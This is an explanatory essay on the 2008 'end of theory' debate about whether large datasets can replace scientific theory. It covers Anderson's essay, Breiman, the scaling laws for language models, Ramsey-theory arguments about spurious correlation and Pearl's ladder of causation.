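# The "end of theory" debate and what it teaches about replacing understanding with scale

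## The 2008 claim and what it meant

The "end of theory" debate is about whether scientists can do without theories once they have enough data. It takes its name from an essay that Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, published in June 2008. Anderson's end-of-theory claim was that very large datasets let researchers drop models and mechanisms and rely on correlation, the fact that two things tend to go together. Most of the scientists who answered him in the following weeks rejected the claim. The debate continues, partly because programs that learn from data have since beaten hand-built theory in several fields, and partly because people now have to decide how far to trust AI systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

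### What Anderson wrote

*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) starts from the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Box meant this as a defence of approximation. According to SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), the full sentence comes from a 1987 textbook in which Box and Norman Draper used a polynomial to approximate a true curve and explained that the mismatch did not necessarily make the polynomial less useful. Anderson took the maxim more as an admission of defeat. He argued that scientists had settled for wrong models because they had no alternative, and that companies like Google, with petabytes of data, no longer had to. In a radio interview that summer, WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, he put the whole Library of Congress at a couple of terabytes and said that Google processed a petabyte, or a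 thousand terabytes, every 72 minutes.

Most of the evidence in the essay came from Google. The company ranked web pages by the statistics of the links pointing to them, without asking why one page was better than another. It also matched advertisements to pages without knowing anything about either, and translated between languages without "knowing" them. Kevin Kelly's *The Google Way of Science*, in The Technium, described how the translation worked. Google's engineers trained their French and English system on Canadian documents that exist in both languages, and the software learned which phrases matched. Anderson thought that with enough parallel text the same software could translate Klingon into Farsi.

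Anderson then turned to science, his real target. He argued that physics had drifted into speculation because the decisive experiments cost too much. Biology had outgrown the simple genetics of school textbooks, and each discovery seemed to push a complete model further away. He saw the way forward in the work of the geneticist Craig Venter, who had applied "shotgun" sequencing to seawater. In this method, machines read millions of short random fragments of DNA from everything living in a sample, and computers look for overlaps among them. An unfamiliar sequence counted as a sign of a new species, even though Venter could say almost nothing about what the organism looked like or how it lived. Anderson concluded, "Correlation supersedes causation, and science can advance even without coherent models". The magazine's cover had a blunter line, "The End of Science", as Rusbridge noted in *The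 End of Science?* (2008).

The physics example is odd. In the University of Richmond's *Does data mining supersede science?* (2008), a physicist pointed out that particle theory had stalled for lack of data, not because of a flood of it.

### The line that Peter Norvig did not say

The best-known sentence in the essay is an update of Box: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Anderson credited it to Peter Norvig, Google's research director, speaking at a conference that March. Two days after the essay appeared, TheSauce (2008) had already repeated it as the view of Google's head of research in *Google Begat the End of the Scientific Method?*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot.

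Norvig's *All we want are the facts, ma'am* gives a different account. A fact-checker at *Wired* had asked whether he told the conference that all models are wrong "and you don't need them anyway". Norvig replied that he had quoted Box's own words, and that his point was that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer may as well learn one quickly from data. *Wired* then printed a new quotation that contradicted this reply. Norvig called it "a silly statement" and said he disagreed with it. When he asked Anderson about the article later that summer, Anderson told him, "I was going for a reaction." The web version of Anderson's essay still carried the false quotation in March 2013. *Wired* had issued a correction four days after publication, but it concerned which Google software a research computing cluster would run.

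That admission rests on Norvig's memory of a conversation, but Anderson also retreated in public. In the WNYC Studios interview he asked to "delete the word 'obsolete'" and compared big data to a microscope or a telescope, a new instrument alongside the old ones. He still held that correlation was "enough" for the time being, that theory would follow some day, and that until then the Google approach might let people act without knowing why things happen. A blogger at Denim and Tweed complained in *On the Media on Science 2.0* (2008) that Anderson was repeating the same mistakes without the headline.

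Whether Anderson believed the strong version matters less than it might seem, because other people have taken it seriously enough to argue with it for years. In their 2019 paper *Big data: the end of the scientific method?*, Sauro Succi and Peter Coveney still used it, slightly reworded, as the standard statement of the extreme position.

### The first replies

Within days, *The End of Theory?*, from Ed Felten's group at Princeton, the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argued that enough data can rule out coincidence but cannot show what kind of causation lies behind a correlation. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), welcomed the giant datasets but objected that the purpose of science is to understand the world, and that a science without hypotheses would have given up that purpose. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2009), in *The end of theory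 in science?*, a column in the journal *EMBO Reports*, was the rudest of the three and thought Anderson did not understand much about science.

### The words in dispute

Two quantities have a *correlation* when knowing one improves a guess about the other. The CITP reply used spinach as an example. Suppose people who eat more spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle. Or people in poor health, who tend to be weak, may avoid spinach, perhaps because it harms them, in which case a campaign for more spinach would do damage. Both explanations lead to the same correlation, so collecting the same data on a million more people would not show which is right.

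A person could tell them apart by knowing the *mechanism*, meaning the parts and causes that produce an outcome, in enough detail to say what changing them would do. A toilet cistern stops filling because the rising water lifts a float, which shuts a valve. Someone who knows this can say what will happen if the float sticks, without ever having seen one stick.

A *model* is a simplified representation of part of the world, and it can be as small as one number. In Norvig's example, a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips, and the model is the resulting estimate of a 51.3% chance of heads on the next flip. The *theory* is what one has to assume before using the model, for instance that the coin will keep behaving as it has and that the price of gold doesn't affect how it lands. Theory in this sense means any prior knowledge or assumption about the thing under study, from equations to the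 choice of what to measure. A recent critique of machine-learning research, *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, has nearly the same definition.

Anderson seems to have used "theory" more narrowly, to mean hypotheses that a scientist forms in advance and then tests. Much of the quarrel comes from this difference. The end-of-theory claim fails if theory includes every assumption, because nobody has ever analysed data without assumptions. But if theory means explicit hypotheses about causes, data might replace some of it, and we have to look at cases to find out.

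Being able to predict something is also different from being able to explain it. Kelly remarked in The Technium that a doctor can often predict the course of an illness and treat its symptoms without finding the cause. In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), the statistician Galit Shmueli complained that many disciplines use statistical models almost only for causal explanation and then assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) lists economics and psychology among the fields that mostly seek explanations, and language processing and bioinformatics among those that mostly seek predictions.

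Carroll's example from astronomy shows what explanation adds. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found, in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, that the square of a planet's orbital period T grows as the cube of the size of its orbit, r. Later that century Isaac Newton derived the rule from a law of gravity. In modern notation, with G for the gravitational constant and M for the mass of the sun,

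$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3$$

Kepler's rule already works for the planets. Newton's version shows how the constant in that rule depends on the mass of the central body, so it also works for Jupiter's moons. It also lets us calculate how the Earth's year would change if the sun were heavier, a case that no record of the planets contains.

*Overfitting* means fitting the accidents of past data, which makes a model fail on new cases, like a student who has only memorised the answers to last year's exam. Fernando Pereira, a machine-learning researcher, made this his main objection to Anderson in *The End of Theory* (Earning My Turns, 2008), arguing that without well-chosen constraints, which come from scientific theories, all the number crunching "will just memorize the experimental data". The usual protection is a *held-out test*, which checks the model on data its builder set aside, much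 as a teacher keeps back a few questions that no student has seen.

A held-out test does not show how a model will perform under conditions that are absent from all of the data. Someone who learns to drive in a dry summer and passes a driving test that same summer has not shown that they can drive on ice. A difference between the cases used to build or test a model and the cases it is later used on is called *distribution shift*.

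Anticipating such a shift requires knowing something about the *data-generating process*, which is everything that determines which data appear, including the people and machines that record them. For example, a restaurant's online rating depends on the food, but also on which diners write reviews, whether the owner offers a free dessert for a review, and what the website deletes. If the owner stops offering free desserts, the rating may fall even though the cooking hasn't changed.

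### Three claims in one essay

Anderson conflated three claims that need separate answers: that data can suggest hypotheses, that prediction can succeed without explanation, and that science needs no models.

Hardly anyone disputed that data can suggest hypotheses. The University of Richmond physicist, who found the essay "deeply silly", agreed that searching for patterns without knowing what one is looking for had become common and was changing some sciences. He added that such searches were valuable because they helped people build models, which they then test in the ordinary way. By 2019 this was close to a textbook view. *Perspective: Dimensions of the scientific method* describes the change in biology, where researchers measure thousands of genes to see which become more active under some condition, instead of testing one chosen gene. Anderson's microscope comparison fits this claim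 well, but the claim is much weaker than saying that theory is over.

It is also true that prediction can sometimes succeed without explanation, and Google's products were evidence of this. The argument here was over how widely it holds. An advertiser who wants to know which readers will click can ignore their reasons as long as the readers keep behaving the same way, but someone who wants to change what people eat cannot, for the reason given in the spinach example. Pigliucci, arguing the other side, conceded that whether the "why" matters depends on the question. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, would soon test a separate question, which was how long a correlation stays predictive.

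The controversial claim was that science needs no models, and Anderson's own examples support it poorly. PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages, is a model by its inventors' own description. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, defined the score of a page A as

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

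where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page links to many others. Brin and Page called this "a model of user behavior". They imagined a surfer who clicks links at random and now and then gets bored and starts again on a random page; a page's score reflects how often the surfer lands on it. Real people do not behave like this. Princeton University's *Case Study*, a programming exercise, points out that nobody chooses links with equal probability. So PageRank is wrong and useful in exactly Box's sense. It also rests on a theory, borrowed from the counting of academic citations, that a link is a rough sign of quality. What Anderson got right is how little the model assumes: it contains nothing about the subject of any page.

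Venter's ocean survey needed more theory than PageRank did. *The Sorcerer II Global Ocean Sampling Expedition* (Rusch, Halpern and colleagues, 2007) reported 7.7 million DNA reads from 41 sites. DNA reads don't come with species labels, so biologists commonly tell microbes apart by comparing the 16S gene, which changes slowly and occurs in organisms that otherwise have little in common. Two microbes count as the same species if their 16S sequences are at least 97% identical. The choice of gene comes from evolutionary biology. The 97% threshold is a convention, and members of one species can still differ considerably. For example, two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* can carry substantially different sets of genes. Biologists need a rule of this kind before they can call Anderson's "statistical blip" a new species.

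Anderson's figure of "thousands" of new species also looks generous. A later review, *Strategies for Natural Products Discovery from Uncultured Microorganisms*, reports that Venter's pilot study in the Sargasso Sea found 1,800 kinds of organism, 148 of them new, though the pilot covered only one stretch of ocean. Still, the survey found things that nobody had predicted, without a hypothesis about a particular microbe to guide it. Only about 30% of the reads that Rusch and colleagues collected closely matched any of the 584 microbial genomes they used for comparison.

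Particle physics is a harder case for Anderson because it already had petabytes of data. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who replied in *Chris Anderson* (2008), thought the field's example suggested that theory becomes more important as data grow. He accepted that biology and the social sciences might turn out differently, but asked for an argument for why they would.

In The Technium, Kelly offered the most sympathetic revision of the essay's claim. He doubted that Google's systems worked without any model and thought they might contain an implicit one that their builders could not see. In that case, only "the end of theories we understand" had arrived.

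## The case that enough data can do without theory

Anderson's essay was a provocation, but people who build predictive systems had made the same case more carefully. An early version came from an argument in statistics about what a model is for.

### Breiman's two cultures

When Leo Breiman joined Berkeley's statistics department in 1980, after thirteen years as a consultant, he found that nearly all articles in the leading journals began by assuming a model. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's blood tests, into an output, such as whether the patient survives. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians guessed a formula for the inside of the box, used the data to fill in its numbers, and read those numbers as facts about nature. He called this the data modeling culture. He preferred the algorithmic modeling culture,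 which treats the inside of the box as unknown. Its members look for any function that predicts the output accurately, and they judge it by a held-out test.

Breiman thought the conclusions of the data modelers were often about their formula and had little to do with nature, and that the usual checks would not reveal this. He made up a dataset with seven variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and a straight-line model passed the standard tests until the curvature was extreme. Many different models can also fit about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of them typically come within 1% of the best, each giving a different account of which variables matter.

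Breiman's most striking example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient would survive was wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical research, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Breiman's own method, the random forest, builds many decision trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. It was wrong 12.3% of the time. Nobody can follow how a hundred trees combine to produce a prediction, but Breiman could still measure how much the forest relied on each variable by shuffling that variable's values among the patients and seeing how much the error rose. The forest relied mainly on two closely related variables, and either one alone gave an error of 14.3%. The two variables that looked most important in the logistic regression gave 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone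 would survive.

If this holds generally, accuracy and understanding conflict less than is usually assumed, because a model that predicts badly is also a poor guide to what matters. But Breiman was testing his own method on only 155 patients. The statistician Brad Efron warned in a published reply that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method.

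Breiman's argument concerned method more than the amount of data, and he did not reject theory. One of his successes as a consultant was a program that detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. It used 1,500 yes-or-no questions that he designed after researching how chlorine shows up in the measurements. An earlier attempt to predict Los Angeles smog from more than 450 weather variables, using the cruder tools of the 1970s, failed.

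He also acknowledged that the theory behind the algorithmic approach makes one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. In practice this means that future cases come from the same source as past ones. In his reply, the statistician David Cox conceded that a black box is sometimes the better choice under such conditions, and gave flood forecasting as a likely example. He added that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays.

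### More data against better methods

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, is the clearest statement of the claim that enough data can make up for a lack of theory. Its title plays on the physicist Eugene Wigner's essay about the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics. The researchers thought physics was lucky to have laws as simple as force equals mass times acceleration, whereas even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They argued that people who study language should stop trying to write elegant theories and make use of data instead.

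In 2006 Google released a table of how often each sequence of up to five words occurred in a trillion words of web text. The text was full of misspellings and broken sentences, and nobody had marked the parts of speech. But it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, an older and carefully corrected collection, and Halevy and colleagues judged that its size outweighed its flaws. Their general rule was that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". KDnuggets' *Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (2015) explains that "simple" here describes the idea behind a model, and that such a model may still contain millions of numbers.

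The best demonstration is an older paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001), which studied how well programs choose between words that people mix up, such as "weather" and "whether". They removed the word from a sentence and had the program restore it. Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody had to label the training examples by hand. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and tested five learning methods on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

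The simplest method only counts neighbouring words. To choose between "weather" and "whether" in "She asked ___ it would rain," the program picks whichever appeared more often between "asked" and "it" in its training text. If neither appeared there, it uses the counts for "asked" alone, then "it" alone, and finally picks whichever word is more common overall. The program uses no rules of grammar and no information about what either word means. Yet with 10 million words of training text, it beat all the other methods trained on 1 million, including the best one in the published literature.

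The counting program was the worst of the group at a billion words, although the result is often retold as a victory for simple methods. Comparing the methods on small datasets turned out to be a poor way to choose between them. Banko and Brill also looked at the mistakes that one of the better methods still made after a billion words. More text might have fixed 57% of them. Another 42% came from sentences where the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, and more data would not help there unless the program used other information.

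Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), tested what happens when the extra data lack correct answers. For choosing between "then" and "than", a million correctly labelled words gave 96.2% accuracy and a billion gave 98.8%, about two thirds fewer errors. When programs labelled the additional text themselves, accuracy peaked at 97.2%, then dropped to 95.9% with still more text.

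Research on machine translation produced similar results. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens (words or punctuation marks) and found that a crude method, which they named Stupid Backoff, worked nearly as well as a much more sophisticated one.

Halevy and colleagues pointed out that more data helps because most of what people write consists of things that are individually rare but collectively common, and a small sample misses most of them. They also suspected that many tasks have a threshold amount of data above which a method starts to work well. James Hays and Alexei Efros had built a program that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph, and it worked badly with thousands of photographs to draw on but well with millions. The number of possible images is astronomical, but people care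 about only a limited number of differences between them, and a billion examples might cover most of those.

A commenter on The Noisy Channel's 2009 blog post about *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* objected that the program could only work for places like the Eiffel Tower, which millions of people have photographed. Norvig replied that the program doesn't need a picture of the street in question, because it can borrow from pictures of other streets.

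Cost was another argument for relying on data. One project had spent $10,000 a page to encode a chemistry textbook as formal rules, and nobody could afford to do that for the trillion pages that people had already written for free on the web.

### What Norvig believed

Two of the three authors, Norvig and Pereira, had publicly rejected Anderson's claim. In his reply to *Wired*, Norvig argued more narrowly that no simple equation describes the behaviour of people or other messy systems, but that a flexible model can serve instead where the data are dense enough.

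"Flexible" here means non-parametric. A parametric model has a fixed shape, such as a straight line, and the data determine only a few numbers, like its slope. In a non-parametric model, the data also determine the shape. For example, one could estimate the price of a flat by averaging the prices of the ten most similar flats sold recently. This needs no formula for house prices, but it needs plenty of recent sales nearby, which is why density matters. Someone must also decide what makes two flats similar, and the method assumes that the market hasn't moved since those sales.

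Norvig's own example was the usual spelling correction program, which learns from text rather than from linguists. Its designers still assume that a word's probability depends on the words just before it, that word use stays the same over time, and that small typing errors are more common than large ones. Norvig also retold an old joke about a student who wires a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions about tic-tac-toe. The student's teacher, Marvin Minsky, shuts his eyes "so that the room will be empty". The network still has preconceptions, but the student doesn't know what they are.

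Norvig was more combative towards Noam Chomsky, who complained at MIT in 2011 that statistical researchers counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as success. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words. "I before E" alone is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" sounds like better knowledge of English but lowers accuracy to 75%, because words like "science" and "society" outnumber words like "receive". Norvig admitted that a big table of letter frequencies, which would be far more accurate than either rule, gives no concise insight into spelling. But he thought people could still learn from such models by studying where they fail and how they improve with more data.

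Norvig also tested Chomsky's 1957 argument that statistics could not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Chomsky's example was "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although no English speaker had met it before. Norvig trained a crude word model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it assigned the sentence a probability about 10,000 times higher than that of the same words in reverse order.

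### "What", not "why"

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier brought the case to a general audience in their 2013 book *Big Data*. They expected society to give up some of its obsession with causes and settle for knowing what happens without knowing why. One of their examples was Farecast, a service that advised travellers whether to buy an air ticket now or wait. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had started it with about 12,000 price observations collected over 41 days. The program predicted price changes without any explanation of why airlines make them, and travellers don't need that explanation to decide when to buy.

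The book also gives a medical example. Carolyn McGregor and her colleagues recorded the heartbeat, breathing and other vital signs of premature babies, and found that these tend to become unusually steady before a serious infection. This was unexpected, because a doctor might take steadiness as a good sign. The change can appear a day before visible symptoms, and staff can act on it without knowing why it happens, though they still need medical theory to decide what to do next.

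Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier argued for looking for correlations first, because they are quick and inexpensive to find, often good enough to act on, and useful for deciding which causes are worth investigating. They did not endorse the end-of-theory claim, and noted that theory guides people in choosing what data to collect and how to analyse it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately ...". He meant search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning. His reason was that computing power keeps getting cheaper. The computing power available barely changes during one project, so researchers get ahead by building in what they know about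 the problem. A few years later, somebody with far more computing power and a more general method overtakes them.

He described the same pattern in several fields. In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how strong players think, but the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced the edges and shapes that researchers had defined by hand. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are plausible later additions.

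Sutton's lesson is bitter because building in human knowledge helps at first and is more satisfying to work on, even though it eventually loses to more general methods. He warned against building in "how we think we think", and wanted researchers to build in only general methods for finding and capturing the world's complexity. His claim is about how to make programs perform well, so it doesn't settle whether people can understand something without theories. He also chose his cases after their outcomes were known, and some of them, such as chess and Go, have exactly known rules and let a program generate as much practice as it needs.

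Sutton is less sure than many people that the success of large language models, which learn by predicting text, is the greatest confirmation of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that these models learn to imitate what people say rather than learning what will happen in the world. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge. He thought that systems learning from their own experience might overtake them, which would make language models another example of the losing approach of relying on human knowledge.

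### Scaling laws

Sutton's lesson is that more computation wins in the end, but it doesn't specify by how much. *Scaling laws* are formulas that quantify the gain. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured them in 2017 for several tasks, including translation and speech recognition. The best-known version comes from Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

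They measured *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct token a probability p has a loss of −ln p on that token, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Researchers average this over many tokens. For models large enough that data are the limiting factor, Kaplan and colleagues found

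$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

where L is the loss, D is the number of tokens in the training data and D_c is a constant. This is a *power law*: multiplying the data by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same proportion. Ten times as much data multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.095, or about 0.80. A model with a loss of 3.0 would improve to about 2.4, which raises the typical probability it gives to the correct token from 5% to 9%. The next improvement of 20% takes ten times as much data again. Similar formulas hold for the size of the model and the amount of computation, and Kaplan and colleagues found that details such as the network's depth and width mattered much less.

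The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is never fully predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula in which the loss stays above about 1.7, however much data or computation is used. They also found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed a model four times its size trained on about a fifth as much text.

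The researchers found these scaling laws by training many models of different sizes and plotting the losses on logarithmic axes, where the points lay close to a straight line. Theorists have since proposed explanations for the line, but the exponent 0.095 came from measurement, not from an account of how networks learn. Kepler similarly fitted his rule for planetary motion to observations before Newton explained it. Scaling laws let developers predict the loss of a model many times larger than any they have trained, which is a remarkable success for a correlation. They don't show when the line will bend or what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

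### The argument in four premises

None of these people made the whole argument in one place. Together, their reasons support the conclusion that a model trained on enough data, and tested on data not used in training, can do the work that used to require a theory. That conclusion rests on four premises.

1. **Relations found in large data persist in use.** The words around "whether" will be much the same next year, and steady vital signs will still precede infection in the next group of babies.
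2. **Size removes error.** With enough examples, accidents average out, rare cases appear often enough to learn from, and flaws such as the misspellings in Google's web text stop mattering.
3. **Success on held-out data shows success in use.** Someone who has tested a model on cases it never saw in training knows how well it will work, and doesn't need to know how it works.
4. **Prediction supplies what we wanted from theory.** People valued theories because theories told them what to expect and what to do, and an accurate model can tell them both.

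Critics of the end-of-theory claim can accept every experiment in this section and still dispute each of these premises.

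## The case that data say nothing without theory

The opposite view is that nobody can learn anything from data without bringing some theory to them. Its four main arguments come from philosophy, pure mathematics, the study of causes and the physics of forecasting. The mathematical argument is the weakest, although it sounds the most rigorous.

### Induction needs assumptions

Induction means drawing a general conclusion from a limited number of observations. In the 18th century, the philosopher David Hume pointed out that observations alone never justify this step. No matter how many sunrises we have seen, we can conclude that the sun will rise tomorrow only if we assume that the future will resemble the past. Even counting sunrises requires the idea that they are all the same kind of event.

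The philosopher Mel Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning requires background assumptions. All induction requires them, and machine learning is a form of induction because a program extends patterns from its training examples to new cases. Anyone who believes in theory-free learning must therefore either reject the standard account of induction or accept that the learning works only because somebody supplied some theory. Andrews recommends the second option, mainly because the belief in theory-free learning leads to bad science.

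The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, are a mathematical version of Hume's point. Suppose a hidden rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight settings of three switches, and a program has seen the answers for seven of them. Two rules fit these answers, and they disagree about the eighth setting. If all rules are equally likely, no program can predict the eighth answer better than a coin flip. A program can improve on that only by favouring some rules over others, such as simple ones. The theorems treat every possible world as equally likely, but the actual world is full of regularities. They show that a learner needs some assumption, though it may be a very general one.

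Andrews's example of success is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Theory played a part at every stage. The program first compares the sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program combines these comparisons with known structures of similar proteins, refines its estimate of which amino acids lie close together, and calculates where the atoms are. During training, its designers penalised it for chemically impossible bonds. To train and test it, they also needed structures that other scientists had worked out by experiment.

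Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in as many as millions of cells. To find groups of similar cells, they often compress the measurements to a few dozen numbers per cell, reduce those to two with a method called t-SNE or UMAP, and look for clusters in the resulting plot. People recommend this procedure as free of human bias. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known shape. The shape was unrecognisable in the plot, which also showed groupings that the original did not have. Chari and Pachter advised biologists to decide in advance what they are looking for.

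These cases illustrate Andrews's conclusion but don't prove it. AlphaFold 2 contains plenty of theory, but to show that it needed all of it, someone would have to show that a program without that theory does worse. Chari and Pachter exposed the misleading plots by testing the method on a problem with a known answer, a check Breiman would have approved of.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, reply that building a machine-learning model is mostly indifferent to theory. By "theory" they mean the knowledge of the particular field, such as immunology. Their contrast is with the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered or died. The number of infected people changes at the rate

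$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N} - \gamma I$$

where β measures how fast the infection spreads and γ how fast people recover or die. The shape of this equation comes from ideas about contagion and immunity, and the data only fix β and γ.

Termine and colleagues point out that an engineer who has trained an image-recognition network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. Older programs for diagnosing psychiatric disorders needed a researcher to pick out relevant features, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer, but newer networks work directly from the pixels.

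Termine and colleagues accept that AlphaFold contains a lot of theory, that scientists need theory to use any model, and that a model inherits theory from its data because experts decided what to measure and how to label it. They call this inheritance "theory-infection", and consider it "asymptomatic" because it plays no part in building the model. That seems to understate the problem. If doctors mislabel some of the brain scans, the network will learn their mistakes, and an engineer who knows nothing about brains is unlikely to notice. Termine and colleagues also limit their claim to accuracy on new cases from the same distribution as the training data, and leave open whether a field's theory would help under other conditions.

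As with Anderson's essay, much of the disagreement is about what "theory" means. Andrews is right about assumptions in general, but someone building a model may need to know very little about the field, partly because other people have already put their knowledge of it into the data.

### Meaningless patterns in large datasets

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, base their argument on Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. The best-known example is that any party of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. If Anna is one of the six, the other five must include at least three people she knows or at least three she doesn't. Suppose she knows three. If two of them know each other, they and Anna all know each other. If no two of them do, those three are all strangers.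 The same reasoning works if there are three she doesn't know.

Calude and Longo argue that, for any type of correlation, every dataset above a certain size contains an example. This is true even of a record of coin flips, where no pattern helps predict the next flip. So a pattern's presence in a huge dataset is not, by itself, a reason to expect it to continue. They go further and conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

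The modest conclusion is right, but the mathematics gives little support to the alarming one, because the patterns that Ramsey theory guarantees are tiny. A 1947 result of Paul Erdős implies that a group of a billion people could contain no 60 who all know each other and no 60 who are all strangers. A pattern that covers fewer than 60 people in a billion is no use for prediction and would have almost no effect on a program trained on the whole billion. *Ramsey Theory and Big Data* (Pawliuk, 2018) discusses Goodman's theorem, which gives the minimum number of trios made up of three acquaintances or three strangers. In a large group, that minimum is about a quarter of all trios. Flipping a coin to decide who knows whom would also give a quarter on average, so size alone guarantees no more of these trios than chance would produce.

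Ramsey theory also has no bearing on held-out tests. Suppose a thousand people each flip a coin ten times. About one of them will get ten heads, and a careless researcher might conclude that this person has a gift. In the next ten flips, which serve as a held-out test, the same person will get about five heads. Calude and Longo show that such patterns must exist in the data where someone finds them, but a held-out test could still catch nearly all of them. They also quote an opposing view from a commentary on a survey of 56,000 students in which heavier drinkers had lower grades. According to the commentary, people can use a correlation for prediction without knowing its cause, as long as the correlation is stable.

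Held-out data protect less well against chance matches when researchers test many candidates on the same data. If a million people each flip a coin twenty times, about one will get ten heads and then another ten. Google Flu Trends ran this kind of risk because its builders looked for matches among millions of search terms.

Adding cases to a dataset makes chance correlations smaller, usually in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. But adding variables creates more pairs that could correlate by chance. 100 variables form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 variables form almost 500,000. *Data Science and the Art of Modelling* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2018) mentions a correlation of 0.9926 between divorces in Maine and American margarine consumption. The data cover only ten years, so the correlation rests on ten cases. Correlations like this turn up when someone compares many statistics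 that each have very few cases.

Extra data can also help less than expected. Ordinarily, four times as much data halves the error of an average. In *Big data*, Succi and Coveney warn that this rule fails in systems where one event makes another more likely, such as turbulent air or financial markets, because extreme events are far more common there. They estimate that halving the error could take 256 times as much data for a quantity that depends very heavily on the extremes. They want researchers to combine big data with "big theory" instead of choosing between them.

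### Seeing and doing

Anderson's critics often repeated that correlation is not causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out exactly what correlation lacks. His *ladder of causation*, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) credits to a 2018 book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, sorts questions into three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining.

Imagine that someone has recorded a barometer and the weather for 100 days.

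| Barometer | Days | Days with a storm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| High | 70 | 6 | 9% |
| All days | 100 | 30 | 30% |

On the rung of seeing, the question is how likely a storm is when the barometer reads low. The answer is 24 out of 30:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = 0.80$$

On the rung of doing, the question is how likely a storm is if somebody forces the needle down. Pearl writes this with a *do*:

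$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.30$$

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings storms. If someone forces the needle down, its position no longer depends on the pressure and the weather is unaffected, so storms still come at their usual rate of 30 days in 100.

That second answer requires both the table and the knowledge that barometers don't cause weather. Someone who thought the needle controlled the storms could accept every figure in the table and still expect 80%. As with the spinach, another million days of records would not settle the disagreement.

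The rung of imagining is about what would have happened in a particular case. On a stormy day when the barometer read low, would the storm have come if someone had held the needle up? Even an experiment may not answer such questions. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial's results would be the same in both cases.

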